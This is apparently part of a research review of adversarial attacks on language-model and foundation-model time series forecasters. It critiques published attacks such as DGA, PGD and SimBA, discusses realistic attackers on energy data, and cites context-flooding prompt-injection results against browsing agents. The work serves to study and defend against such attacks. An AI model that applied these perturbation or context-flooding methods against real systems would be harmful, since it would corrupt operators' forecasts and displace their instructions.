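The whole attack takes two queries. Ma and colleagues paid $99 a month for 10,000 calls to TimeGPT, so at that price an attack costs about two cents.

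### One number, two patterns

Δ is a single number, however long the history is, which limits what the attacker can learn. For example, if four readings average 100, a budget of 2 per cent allows changes of 2.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 103 | 98 | 99 |
| Probe | +0.4 | −0.8 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| "Gradient" if Δ = +3 | +7.5 | −3.75 | +5 | −15 |
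| Step if Δ = +3 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| "Gradient" if Δ = −3 | −7.5 | +3.75 | −5 | +15 |
| Step if Δ = −3 | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |

Four readings can go up or down in 16 combinations. The attack can use only two of them, the probe's own pattern of signs and its opposite. With 96 readings there are about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations, and the attack can still use only two. The division in step 5 does not give each reading its own estimate. The fourth reading has the largest "gradient" only because its probe happened to be the smallest.

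A true gradient would give the most harmful direction for each reading separately. If all 96 readings influence the forecast equally and the forecast responds in proportion to small changes, the better of DGA's two patterns has, on average, only about 8 per cent of the effect of moving every reading in its most harmful direction, because most of the ups and downs in a random pattern cancel out. Combining the results of many probes would gradually recover the individual directions. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, the older technique that Liu and colleagues start from, normally does this by taking many small steps with a fresh probe each time, which takes more queries.

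So DGA takes few resources to run but is not good at finding the changes that most harm the forecast. Consistent with this, Ma and colleagues found that attacks using TimesFM's actual gradients did considerably more damage at the same budget.

### Does the step go the right way?

The stated goal is to minimise the distance to the target. In the table's example, Δ = +3 means that the probe increased this distance, so the attacker should apply the opposite changes, −2, +2, −2, +2. But the published formula adds ε times the sign of the gradient, which gives +2, −2, +2, −2, the same direction as the probe. When Δ is −3, the probe reduced the distance, but the formula reverses its direction. In both cases, the step pushes the forecast away from the target if the forecast responds roughly in proportion to the changes. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, σ should be −1, but the update behaves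 as if it were +1.

This doesn't seem to be a misprint in the paper, since the code on the project page has the same plus sign.

The reported errors still validly measure the effect of the altered histories. Moving an accurate forecast in almost any direction makes it worse, so a wrong sign does not necessarily reduce the damage. But if the sign is wrong, the results are poor evidence that an attacker can steer a forecast towards a chosen outcome, which is the more worrying ability.

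However, Liu and colleagues show a plot in which the distribution of attacked forecasts moves towards a bell curve, as it should if the attack were pulling them towards white noise. The forecast may not respond in proportion, given that the step is so much larger than the probe, or the experiments may have used a different version of the code. Anyone with a TimeGPT subscription could run the attack with both signs and compare the results.

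### How much damage did it do?

Liu and colleagues tested six forecasters: LLMTime with each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, plus Time-LLM and TimeGPT. The five datasets were ETTh1 and ETTh2 (hourly readings from electricity transformers), Istanbul traffic, weather and exchange rates. They used the 96-step histories and 2 per cent budget described earlier, and added Gaussian noise of the same intensity for comparison.

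The attack's effect varies widely across models and datasets. For LLMTime with GPT-4 on Istanbul traffic, the MSE was 0.805 on clean data, 0.883 with random noise (10 per cent higher) and 1.417 under attack (76 per cent higher). For TimeGPT on ETTh1, the attack raised the MSE only from 0.059 to 0.060.

Random noise did at least as much harm as the attack with Time-LLM on ETTh1 (measured by MSE), LLaMA 2 on ETTh2 (measured by MAE) and Mistral on the weather data. According to the paper's abstract, the attacks cause "much more severe performance degradation than random noise". This is true of GPT-4 on the traffic data but not in general. The exceptions are not very surprising, because the attack also uses a random pattern and makes only one informed choice, which is whether to apply that pattern or its opposite.

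Gaussian noise is also an imperfect control for DGA, because it barely changes many readings and moves a few a lot, whereas DGA moves every reading by the full budget. A better control would move each reading up or down at random by the full budget, without any queries. Comparing DGA with that control would show how much the two queries add to the attack's effect.

The probe queries may be of little use against a digit-string forecaster. LLMTime samples its continuations at random, so two queries with the same history can return different forecasts, and Δ combines the probe's effect with this random variation. When the random variation dominates, the choice between the two patterns is effectively random. In that case, GPT-4's large error on traffic would be due more to the forecaster's fragility than to the quality of the search. An operator might find this more worrying, because the attacker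 would hardly need access to the model.

The same percentage budget also affects different series differently. Major exchange rates usually move by less than 1 per cent a day, so randomly raising or lowering each day's rate by 2 per cent produces changes larger than most of the real movements. For a temperature series in Celsius with a mean near zero, 2 per cent of the mean is a tiny change. So a bigger effect on one dataset than another doesn't show that the model is more vulnerable there.

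A second team, Ma and colleagues, ran DGA on three energy datasets: ETTh2, hourly demand in northern Illinois, and hourly consumption in Romania. The table gives the MAE before and after the attack.

| Dataset | TimeGPT | Time-LLM | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 0.269 → 0.345 | 0.257 → 0.368 | 0.245 → 0.324 |
| Northern Illinois | 0.282 → 0.448 | 0.480 → 0.555 | 0.257 → 0.425 |
| Romania | 0.154 → 0.423 | 0.403 → 0.534 | 0.208 → 0.397 |

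The error rose in all nine cases, from a 16 per cent increase for Time-LLM in Illinois to a 175 per cent increase for TimeGPT in Romania. In another test, Time-LLM's error in forecasting the exchange rate between the US and Australian dollars roughly tripled, from 0.125 to 0.396.

These figures look more consistent than those of Liu and colleagues, but the attack was probably stronger. Ma and colleagues used a perturbation scale of 0.2, presumably a fifth of a standard deviation. In a region where the standard deviation of demand is about a fifth of the mean, that would be 4 per cent of the mean, twice the earlier budget. They also report making sure the attacks succeeded before testing their detector on them. The table therefore shows what DGA can do at a strength that works. It has no random-noise column, so it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the direction of the changes.

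The effect on individual forecasts varies considerably around the averages. Ma and colleagues list some of the altered histories that their detector missed. One of them tripled the MAE of a TimesFM forecast of Illinois demand, from 0.406 to 1.245. Another on the same series lowered it from 0.298 to 0.270. An attacker who needs a bad forecast on a particular day therefore can't rely on a single probe to produce one.

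### Changing only a few readings

DGA alters the entire history, which few attackers could do. *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting* (Liu and Jiang, 2025), an ICLR workshop paper, adds a second limit to the optimisation problem by allowing at most k of the changes in ρ to be nonzero. The attacker therefore has to decide which readings to alter as well as how to alter them.

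There are about 1.3 trillion ways to choose nine readings out of 96, too many to try. Liu and Jiang use a method based on *subspace pursuit*, an algorithm from signal processing for finding a few important elements among many. The original algorithm starts with a shortlist of k positions, which correspond to time steps in the attack. It adds the k further positions that best account for what the shortlist leaves unexplained, refits the values at all of them, keeps the k largest and repeats until the fit stops improving. Because it refits each time, it can drop a position that looked useful at first.

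Liu and Jiang tested the forecasters used in the DGA experiments and report that altering 10 per cent of the input significantly degraded forecasts on diverse datasets. For a 96-hour history, that is nine readings.

A sparse attack should need more queries than DGA, however, because the attacker has to find out how much each reading influences the forecast. A single DGA probe can't show this, since the sizes in its "gradient" reflect only the sizes of the random probe. Testing 96 readings one at a time takes 97 queries, including one for the unaltered history. That many TimeGPT calls cost only about a dollar, but the provider might find a burst of nearly identical requests easier to spot.

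Zhang and colleagues also limit both the share of steps altered and the size of each change, but they don't search for which steps to alter. By default, they alter the most recent readings, which they found tend to have the most influence.

Ma and colleagues ran their own sparse attack on TimesFM, again with the Illinois data. They altered 40 per cent of the 256 readings, which is still about 100, and made each change larger to compensate. The MAE was 0.403, against 0.425 when they altered every reading. An attacker can apparently alter fewer readings by making larger changes, but whether that helps depends on whether the operator is more likely to notice many changes or large ones.

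Most of the evidence on black-box attacks against these forecasters comes from one group. Liu and Jiang are also listed first and second on the DGA paper, and the page for their wider project, *Attack LLMs in TS*, lists the two attacks as the first two parts of a planned three-part series.

### Who could do this in practice?

Few people can carry out this attack, because the attacker must alter the readings, know the rest of the history, and query the victim's model or a copy of it.

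The field evidence mostly concerns the first requirement. Ma and colleagues cite three works on inverters. One, by Barua and Al Faruque (2020), describes how to disable a solar inverter without contact by spoofing its Hall sensor, which measures a current from the magnetic field it produces. Another, from 2025, concerns electromagnetic interference with inverters, and the third covers how cyberattacks on smart inverters could affect the grid and the energy market. These works support the claim that outsiders can corrupt what an inverter measures. Disabling an inverter doesn't show that an attacker could write a chosen pattern of small ups and downs into four days of hourly data, which is a much more delicate task.

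There is even less evidence for smart meters. Ma and colleagues include them among the partly trusted sources but don't cite a case in which someone altered meter readings to mislead a forecast. People do tamper with electricity meters to lower their bills, but that makes one household's consumption look smaller rather than creating a pattern tuned to a forecasting model.

Scale is another obstacle. To move a regional total by 20 megawatts using home solar inverters of 5 kilowatts each, an attacker would have to misreport the full output of 4,000 of them. False output would be obvious at night, when the inverters should report zero. Compromising the manufacturer's cloud service, which may handle readings from many inverters, would be more practical than attacking the devices one by one.

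An intruder in the utility's own database has enough access to alter past values, but might also be able to overwrite the forecast directly. Altering the past values still has an advantage, because if engineers later rerun the model on the stored data, they get the same wrong forecast and the model looks inaccurate.

The attacker who best fits the published assumptions may be a dishonest or compromised data supplier. A company that sells price or weather data to a utility knows and controls every value in the series. It can also subscribe to the same forecasting service as the utility. It would still have to guess how the utility prepares the data and how much history the utility submits, because DGA computes its pattern for one exact input.

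An attacker who can't query the target model could compute the changes on a different model and hope that they also work on the target. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tests this on data from electrical transformers, using conventional neural forecasters instead of language models. Four standard attacks computed on one forecaster raised the squared error of three others by only about 4 to 6 per cent on average.

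The same paper identifies a problem with attacking repeated forecasts, whose input histories overlap. With a 96-hour history and a new forecast every hour, the reading for Monday noon appears in 96 different inputs. An attack computed separately for each input can require that reading to be 20 megawatts too high in one and 20 too low in the next, but a database holds only one value for Monday noon. With DGA the conflict would be severe, because each probe is random and about half of the shared readings would need opposite changes from one hour to the next. An attacker between the database and the model could supply a different version each time, though anyone who compared two consecutive inputs would see that past readings had changed.

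Someone who tampers with live data also has to act before later readings arrive. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack for this setting that works when the attacker can store only a limited stretch of recent data. It alters readings only when the model is confident and the expected error is largest. The attack raised the error of deep-learning forecasters by a factor of up to 2.42 while targeting fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. If it also works on forecasters built like language models, an attacker could distort their forecasts without rewriting stored data.

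## Does the limited context window make attacks easier?

The context window limits how many readings reach the model, and so how many an attacker can usefully alter. A small window might still help an attacker, because planted text or extra rows could push genuine readings out of it. A large window might also help, by giving an attacker with access to the whole history more readings to alter. Researchers have tested how the position of altered readings and the length of the history affect forecasters, but nobody seems to have tested an attack that deliberately fills a forecaster's window.

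### How much history fits in the window?

A digit-string forecaster that writes each reading with three digits uses four tokens per reading, three for the digits and one for the comma. A 96-step history then takes 384 tokens, and a 48-step forecast takes another 192, which normally count towards the same context window. A year of hourly readings takes 35,040 tokens.

Putting many series in one prompt multiplies the number of tokens. One of the datasets that Park and colleagues used contains the hourly electricity consumption of 321 customers. Including 96 steps for every customer would take about 123,000 tokens. They forecast each series separately, so no prompt contained more than one customer's readings. This shortens each prompt, but the input then contains no evidence that one series has suddenly diverged from the other 320.

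Patches take up much less of the window. Chronos-2, for example, turns 16 readings into one token. The table gives the longest history each model received in training, as listed in *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (Pichler, Podest and colleagues, 2026), and the number of days this covers.

| Model | Longest history in training (steps) | Tokens | Days of hourly data | Days of five-minute data |
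|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 16,256 | 508 | 677 | 56 |
| Chronos-2 | 8,192 | 512 | 341 | 28 |
| TiRex-2 | 8,192 | 256 | 341 | 28 |
| Toto 2.0 | 4,096 | 128 | 171 | 14 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 2,048 | 128 | 85 | 7 |

TiRex-2 comes from the Austrian company NXAI, where Pichler and colleagues also work. Toto 2.0 comes from Datadog, which sells monitoring software.

### What happens when the window is full?

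When a series is too long for the context window, the usual solution is to keep the latest readings and drop the oldest. The choice is less obvious when text and numbers share the window. LLaMA-2 has a window of 4,096 tokens. At four tokens per reading, four weeks of hourly readings take 2,688 tokens and a two-day forecast takes 192, which leaves 1,216 for the instruction and any staff notes. If someone adds enough text to exceed that space by 1,000 tokens, the software could drop the 250 oldest readings (more than ten days of data), write each reading with fewer digits, or cut the text, possibly including the operator's instruction.

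Current chat models have much larger context windows, often hundreds of thousands of tokens, so an attacker would need far more text to push anything out of the context.

Extra rows could have a similar effect on time series foundation models, which don't read text. If the software selects the last 8,192 rows without checking their timestamps, a meter that starts reporting every minute instead of every hour would fill Chronos-2's window with less than six days of data instead of eleven months. This could happen even if every reading were true. Converting the data to hourly values before forecasting would prevent it.

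Both attacks are only possibilities, and the closest experiments concern other systems. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers (2025)* reports that flooding a page with text became effective against web-browsing agents once the page took up more than 60 to 70 per cent of the agent's context window. The success rate rose sharply as the operator's instructions dropped out of the window. A page of that size displaces the instructions only if other material fills the rest of the window, so part of the effect may come from the instructions carrying less weight among so much text.

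*Bounded Autonomy (2026)* describes an attack on tool-using agents that adds 128-kibibyte messages to their later requests to waste the operator's computing resources. In English, a message of that size is roughly 33,000 tokens. Similar padding in a forecasting prompt could take the space of about 8,000 readings written as digits, or eleven months of hourly data.

Flooding doesn't always work. In *Overcoming State Inertia (2025)*, more than 3,200 tokens of false rule changes failed to make a chat model comply with harmful requests, even with the paper's own protection switched off. The paper's explanation is that the safety rules are encoded in the model's weights as well as in the prompt. In forecasting, however, the number of steps to predict and the unit of the readings appear only in the prompt, so a model that loses them has to guess.

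### Why do the latest readings matter most?

Zhang and colleagues measured which past readings an attacker would most want to alter. For each step in the history, they calculated how strongly a slight change would affect the attacker's objective, then marked the 25 most sensitive steps. Steps close to the start of the forecast were marked most often across datasets with different sampling intervals.

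Moirai also had sensitive steps at the same fixed positions in every dataset, possibly because of how it divides the history into patches. An attacker who knew these positions wouldn't have to search for them. But each reading moves back one position every hour, so a reading altered at a sensitive position for one forecast will no longer be there for the next.

The test relies on gradients, so it covers only four of the study's six models. It leaves out the first Chronos and TabPFN-TS, a forecaster adapted from a model for tables, because both round their inputs to discrete levels. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes.

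Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, offer a possible explanation for the importance of recent readings. A model trained on many kinds of series has to work out which process generated the history as well as predict what that process will do next. The best forecast is an average over all the possible processes:

forecast = sum over processes of (forecast if this process generated the series) × (probability of this process, given the history)

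Predicting the next value may require only the last few readings, but the whole history can help to identify the process that produced them. Butera and colleagues prove that even if each value depends on only the last P readings, a model trained on many series generally needs more than P to reach the lowest possible error. In a simulation where each value depended on the previous two, a model trained on one series came close to that error with two readings, while one trained on 1,000 series needed many more.

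They also tested two foundation models, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL, on traffic, energy and climate data. They supplied the latest 24 readings, skipped the two weeks before them, and added older readings. On most datasets, lengthening this older stretch improved the forecasts in much the same way as lengthening an unbroken history. The model apparently infers where the series is now from the latest readings and what kind of series it is from the older ones. If so, an attacker could shift the forecast by changing a few recent readings but would probably have to alter many older ones to make the series look like a different kind.

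This helps an attacker who controls only a live feed. By noon, someone who takes over a feed at midnight will have supplied only 12 of the 96 readings in an hourly history. But those 12 include the readings that matter most, so the attacker may not need to change anything stored before midnight.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues designed INTARG, their streaming attack, for this situation. They report errors up to 2.42 times as large, but this result should be read with some caution. The attacker had full access to the target, a small convolutional network that predicts one step ahead, and the error figure counts only the attacked steps. INTARG chooses steps where the model's prediction interval, its predicted range for the next value, is unusually wide. They treat a wide interval as a sign of confidence, although they also write that intervals widen in volatile periods. The attack therefore probably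 selects moments when demand is hard to predict, and some of the error might have occurred anyway.

### Do longer histories make attacks stronger?

Zhang and colleagues also lengthened the history from 128 to 512 steps. Under a gradient attack on half of the readings, the forecast error rose more than sevenfold. They conclude that longer histories improve accuracy on clean data but also give an attacker more input to manipulate.

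However, the attacker altered half the readings in each history, which is 64 out of 128 but 256 out of 512, or four times as many. If every altered reading moved the forecast by the same amount, the forecast would move four times as far, even if long histories had no special weakness.

The limit on each change may have grown too, because Zhang and colleagues set it in proportion to the variance of the history. With hourly data, 128 steps cover little more than five days and may miss the weekend, while 512 steps cover three weeks. Suppose including weekends raises the standard deviation of demand from 100 to 120 megawatts. The variance is the square of this, so it rises by 44 per cent, and so does the largest change the attacker can make at each step. In this example, the two effects together would move the forecast about 5.8 times as far, which is most of the way to sevenfold.

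A fair comparison would keep the number of altered readings and the size of the changes fixed. For example, the attacker could alter the last 64 readings by up to 20 megawatts each, first in a 128-step history and then in a 512-step history that ends at the same hour. The longer history would add only 384 older, genuine readings. This test suits an attacker on a live feed. An intruder in the database can alter half of any history, so for that attacker it makes sense to let the number of altered readings grow with the history, as long as the limit on each change stays the same. That limit could be a percentage of each reading's own value, which doesn't depend on the length of the history. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* uses a limit of 10 per cent.

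### Is a longer history worth the risk?

Pichler and colleagues measured how longer histories affect forecast accuracy when nobody has tampered with the data. They used ten forecasting tasks, five of them on electricity prices, and compared each model with a simple baseline that repeats the previous season's values. A skill score of 40 means the model's error is 40 per cent lower than the baseline's, and a negative score means it is higher.

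Chronos-2 scored 43.6 with 512 steps of context, 47.6 with about 2,000 and 47.2 with about 8,000. The first increase reduced its error by 7 per cent, and the second brought no further gain. Lengthening TimesFM 2.5's context from 512 steps to about 16,000 raised its score from 31.5 to 34.8 and reduced its error by 5 per cent.

No model improved on average when it received more history than in training. Pichler and colleagues tested this by removing the software limits that normally prevent it. With the full series of more than 50,000 steps, Chronos-2's score fell to −79, meaning its error was 79 per cent higher than the baseline's. Only TiRex-2 kept its accuracy. An operator who raises the limit to make crowding out harder could therefore harm the forecasts more than the attack would.

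Some series need a long history. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer (2026)* compares example forecasts from models with windows of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 steps, and warns that shorter windows may miss repeating patterns. With five-minute data, 2,048 steps cover just over a week, so a weekly pattern appears only once.

Digit-string forecasters seem to benefit less from a longer history. Park and colleagues tested whether more data helps language models cope with noise by lengthening the history of artificial repeating series from two periods to nine. The language models improved only slightly, while the simple linear model DLinear-S improved a lot.

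On real data, a longer history often made GPT-4o's forecasts less accurate. With LLMTime's prompt, doubling the history from 384 to 768 steps raised the mean absolute error on all three datasets tested. On transformer readings, it rose from 0.232 to 0.330. Across four styles of prompt, the error rose in 7 of 12 cases. The limited context window can't explain this, because 768 readings take only about 3,000 tokens. But the tests used only the last stretch of each series, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

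An operator running Chronos-2 on data like that in the ten tasks could probably submit 2,000 readings instead of 8,000 without losing accuracy. Varying the length of the history can also help expose tampering, an idea Ma and colleagues use in their detector. A shorter history would give a database intruder fewer readings to alter, but it would still include the latest ones, so it would do little against an attacker who tampers with the live feed.

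## Are language-model forecasters more fragile than other forecasters?

Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less resilient to attack than others. This gives a utility worried about tampering a reason to train a small forecaster on its own demand data instead. Their figures support the conclusion on average, but the small models in their comparison had trained on the dataset in question and most of the others had not, which could explain much of the gap. Some foundation models are also far more fragile than others.

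### The same attack on both kinds of model

Besides the six forecasters described earlier, Liu and colleagues ran DGA on iTransformer and TimesNet, two smaller neural networks that learn one dataset at a time. The contrast was sharpest on exchange rates, where the attack more than doubled TimeGPT's MSE, from 0.256 to 0.578, but raised iTransformer's by 44 per cent, from 0.034 to 0.049. On the electrical transformer readings in ETTh1, TimeGPT's MSE rose slightly less than the others', by 2 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for iTransformer (0.071 to 0.075) and 11 per cent for TimesNet (0.073 to 0.081).

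The table shows how much the attack raised each forecaster's MAE, in per cent, calculated from the published errors.

| Forecaster | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | Traffic | Weather | Exchange rates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 23 | 22 | 31 | 53 | 36 | 33 |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 15 | 22 | 56 | 27 | 31 | 30 |
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 17 | 10 | 27 | 24 | 53 | 26 |
| TimeGPT | 3 | 5 | 1 | 65 | 51 | 25 |
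| LLMTime with Mistral | 8 | 13 | 25 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| LLMTime with LLaMA 2 | 3 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 28 | 12 |
| iTransformer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 23 | 18 | 10 |
| TimesNet | 5 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The two small networks have the lowest averages, but LLaMA 2 is close to iTransformer. TimeGPT's high average comes entirely from the weather and exchange-rate data; on the other three datasets it was about as stable as iTransformer. On the exchange-rate data, random noise of the same intensity as the attack raised the MSE of both models by 29 per cent, so they differed only under attack.

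Differences in training seriously confound the comparison. iTransformer and TimesNet trained on the full training portion of each dataset, which was half the data, whereas TimeGPT and LLMTime forecast without any such training. A network that has learned how one electrical transformer behaves can use that knowledge when the latest readings look odd. A zero-shot forecaster relies almost entirely on the 96 readings in its input, all of which the attacker has altered. Time-LLM complicates this explanation because it trained on 10 per cent of each dataset and still had the largest average increase in error. Either that was too little training data or something in its design makes it fragile.

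DGA is also a crude way to rank models, since it chooses between only two patterns of changes. A stronger attack might rank them differently.

Small forecasters can fail badly under attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) describes attacks on SpaceTime, a network that keeps a running summary of the past and updates it with each new reading. On San Francisco traffic data, an attack designed to evade a detector raised the mean absolute error from 0.012 to 0.069, almost six times the clean error. The same kind of attack raised the error by only 14 per cent on river flows and by less than 1 per cent on daily births in the United States. The convolutional network in the INTARG experiments was also vulnerable. Neither study attacked a language-model forecaster.

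### Six foundation models under stronger attacks

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest set of attacks on time series foundation models. They tested TimesFM, Moirai, the first Chronos, TimeMoE, UniTS and TabPFN-TS on eight datasets covering electricity, solar power, electrical transformers, road traffic, cloud computing, weather, sales and births. Each model received 128 past readings and used its published weights without further training.

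Their white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the model's gradients to move every reading a small step in the most harmful direction. If a change exceeds the budget, the attack cuts it back to the limit. It repeats both steps 300 times.

The first of their two black-box attacks, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), estimates the same gradient by nudging one reading at a time and querying the model. With 128 readings, its limit of 500 queries allows at most three full estimates, which probably explains why it was the weakest attack. The second, SimBA, adds a random pattern of changes to the history. If that doesn't help, it subtracts the pattern instead, and if neither works, it tries another pattern. Patterns made of wavelets, short waves confined to one part of the history, did more damage than changes to single readings or long smooth waves.

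To compare models, they first normalise the error by dividing the sum of the misses by the sum of the actual values. In the four-hour example at the start, the misses added up to 12 megawatts and demand to 440, which gives 0.027. Their main measure, relative error deviation (RED), is then:

RED = (error under attack − clean error) / clean error

A RED of 1 means the attack doubled the error. TimesFM had a clean error of 0.36 on solar power and a RED of 48.79 under PGD, so its error under attack was about 0.36 × 49.79, or 17.9.

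The claim that PGD made TimesFM's errors up to 50 times larger comes from this result. The result also means that the forecast missed by about 18 times the average solar output. Solar plants rarely produce more than ten times their average, so many of these forecasts must have been physically impossible, and a range check would have caught them.

The next table shows RED averaged over the eight datasets, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. Each value is an average over several perturbation budgets.

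| Model | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 (14.6 to 48.8) | 2.24 (0.96 to 3.99) |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 1.35 (0.52 to 2.50) |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 (0.04 to 0.81) | 0.77 (0.37 to 1.60) |
| Chronos | Not tested | 0.43 (0.05 to 1.11) |
| Moirai | 0.92 (0.31 to 1.63) | 0.40 (0.06 to 0.72) |
| UniTS | 0.47 (0.06 to 1.46) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.23) |

TimesFM was by far the most fragile. SimBA barely changed UniTS's error, although PGD raised it by almost half on average. Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which round their inputs, were not tested with gradient attacks, so their scores may overstate their robustness. An attacker with the weights could still run a gradient attack on them by using the smooth approximation described earlier.

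PGD did less damage to TimeMoE than SimBA did, even though PGD uses the model's parameters and SimBA does not. An attacker who has the parameters can also run SimBA, so a white-box attacker can do at least as much damage as a black-box one. TimeMoE's low PGD score therefore probably means that its gradients are hard to use, not that the model is robust.

Zhang and colleagues included no conventional forecaster, so their results can't show that foundation models are more fragile than other models. The foundation models they tested differed widely in fragility. Under SimBA, the average RED of TimesFM was more than 30 times that of UniTS, even though the two were similarly accurate on most of the clean data. An operator's choice of foundation model may affect fragility more than the choice between a foundation model and another type of forecaster.

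### Can the attacker choose the new forecast?

The same study tested attacks aimed at the targets described earlier, such as a flipped or drifting forecast. For these attacks, RED is the fraction by which the attack reduced the distance between the original forecast and the target. A score of 1 means the forecast reached the target, and a negative score means it moved further away.

PGD moved TimesFM's forecast 58 per cent of the way to a flipped version, 70 per cent of the way to one half its size, 62 per cent to one twice its size, and nearly 80 per cent to one with a steady drift. SimBA, which does not use gradients, moved it between 42 and 63 per cent of the way. Chronos was much harder to steer. Its forecast moved at most 6 per cent of the way to a target, and attempts to halve or double it pushed it in the wrong direction.

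Changing only part of the forecast was harder for every model. PGD closed 26 to 29 per cent of the distance when the attacker tried to shift only the first or last quarter of a TimesFM forecast. An attacker is therefore more likely to succeed in making tomorrow's whole demand forecast drift upwards than in changing only the evening peak.

The scores for these partial shifts may be unreliable, however. UniTS scored about −5 under SimBA when the target was a shift in one quarter of the forecast, which means the forecast ended about six times as far from the target as it started. But SimBA keeps a change only if it brings the forecast closer to the target, so either the attack and the score measured distance differently or something went wrong in the optimisation.

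### How small were the changes?

Zhang and colleagues write that even minimal changes can have large effects, but they allowed far larger changes than Liu and colleagues, whose limit was 2 per cent of the mean. Zhang and colleagues altered between a quarter of the readings and all of them, and allowed each altered reading to move by 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the history.

A limit based on variance is awkward because variance is in squared units. If demand has a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, its variance is 10,000, but measured in gigawatts its variance is 0.01. The limit makes sense only if the researchers standardised the data first. They probably did, since PGD used the same step size of 0.05 on every dataset.

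On standardised data the variance is about 1, so the limit would be between a quarter of a standard deviation and one standard deviation. For a utility with average demand of 1,000 megawatts and a standard deviation of 100, that is 25 to 100 megawatts, compared with 20 under the 2 per cent budget. The difference is much bigger for solar power, because output is zero every night and the standard deviation is therefore usually at least as large as the mean. Even the smallest limit would be about a quarter of average output, more than ten times what Liu and colleagues allowed.

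Attacks did much less damage in a second test of TimesFM. Ma and colleagues ran PGD on demand data from northern Illinois, and the MAE rose by a factor of 2.6, from 0.257 to 0.665. FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, raised it to 0.534. Their budget of 0.2 was only slightly below Zhang and colleagues' smallest. They also used TimesFM 2.0, which has 500 million parameters, instead of the first version, which has 200 million.

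Their choice of target may matter more than either of these. They pulled the forecast towards zero, which is the average of the series when the data is standardised. Their accuracy figures imply that a flat forecast at that average would have an MSE of about 0.8, and the attack reached 0.673. It had therefore already caused most of the increase in error that this target allowed, whereas an attack that simply maximises the error has no such limit.

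The changes were larger still in a recent defence study. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures the squared distance between the altered and original readings, divided by the variation in the originals. Under DGA, this came to 2.4 on the Illinois data, so on average the changes were larger than the ups and downs of demand. On the same measure, TimesFM's forecasts moved by 0.66 and Time-LLM's by 0.83, so both models damped the changes. A second dataset gave a similar result, with input changes of 2.5 and forecast changes of 0.52 for TimesFM and 1.19 for Time-LLM. On the third, the input changes came to more than 500,000, probably because some stretches of the data were almost constant, so the calculation divided by nearly zero.

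### What happens when sensors fail?

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides another, much wider comparison with conventional forecasters, using faults in the input data. It tested 21 models on six datasets of electricity, transformer and weather readings. Each model forecast 96 steps from a clean history of 336 steps and then from a faulty version of it. The faults affected only the history, so the right answer was the same both times.

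They simulated four kinds of fault:

- a brief shock, such as a spike, with distorted timing;
- a shock to several related series, with the wrong delay or direction in some of them;
- a switch to a new trend, cycle and volatility, with blocks of readings missing around the switch;
- a sensor failure that spreads to readings further down the line.

The benchmark places each fault where it is likely to matter most. It chooses these places partly by hiding stretches of the history from a reference forecaster and measuring how much its forecast changes. This makes the faults a harsher test than random noise, but they were not optimised against the models being tested.

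The first two kinds of fault had little effect. For brief shocks, the median increase in error was 8 per cent for TimesFM, 3 per cent for Chronos and 2 per cent for Moirai, compared with 11 per cent for iTransformer and 13 per cent for PatchTST. These faults are the closest of the four to an attack on a few readings, and they increased the foundation models' errors no more than those of the newer conventional networks.

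The other two kinds caused enormous errors. Over all four kinds, the mean error was 555 times the clean error for TimesFM, 513 times for Chronos and 366 times for Moirai, the three worst results of the 21. A few extreme cases dominate the mean, so the benchmark's own robustness ranking uses the median increase. In that ranking, TimesFM came 18th, Chronos 17th and Moirai 10th, while iTransformer came last. On clean data, TimesFM ranked second, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th. Zhao and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the foundation models as the most accurate on clean data, or as the most fragile.

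Whether the third fault measures fragility is also debatable. If demand really had moved to the steeper trend shown in the history, a good forecaster should continue that trend, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Even the naive method, which repeats the last reading, had a mean error across the four faults 106 times its clean error. The errors of two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU, rose by only 7 and 14 per cent. These networks may respond less to unusual input, which would be a disadvantage when the change is real.

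The results look different if the models are grouped by whether they trained on the dataset, because every model that did had a lower mean squared error under faults than every model that did not. The 14 networks and linear models that trained on it had errors between 0.8 and 90. The other seven, three foundation models and four simple statistical methods that fit only the history they are given, had errors between 118 and 166.

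This pattern fits the confound in Liu and colleagues' comparison. A forecaster that relies only on a series' recent history makes large errors when that history is corrupted, whether it is a large pretrained network or a statistical formula from the 1960s. The foundation models were still somewhat worse than the statistical methods. TimesFM's error under faults was about 26 per cent higher than the naive method's, so lack of training on the dataset may not fully explain the foundation models' errors. Fine-tuning a foundation model on the dataset and repeating the test would show how much of the gap disappears.

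### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that foundation models rely on strong learned expectations, such as regular cycles and smooth curves, and can't recover when a fault violates those expectations. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) offers some indirect support. It examines the training data of Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 and estimates that almost half of the datasets are cyclical, if series driven by day and night or the working week are counted. But strong expectations could just as well protect a model by making it give less weight to an unusual history. Nobody has varied the training data and measured the effect on robustness.

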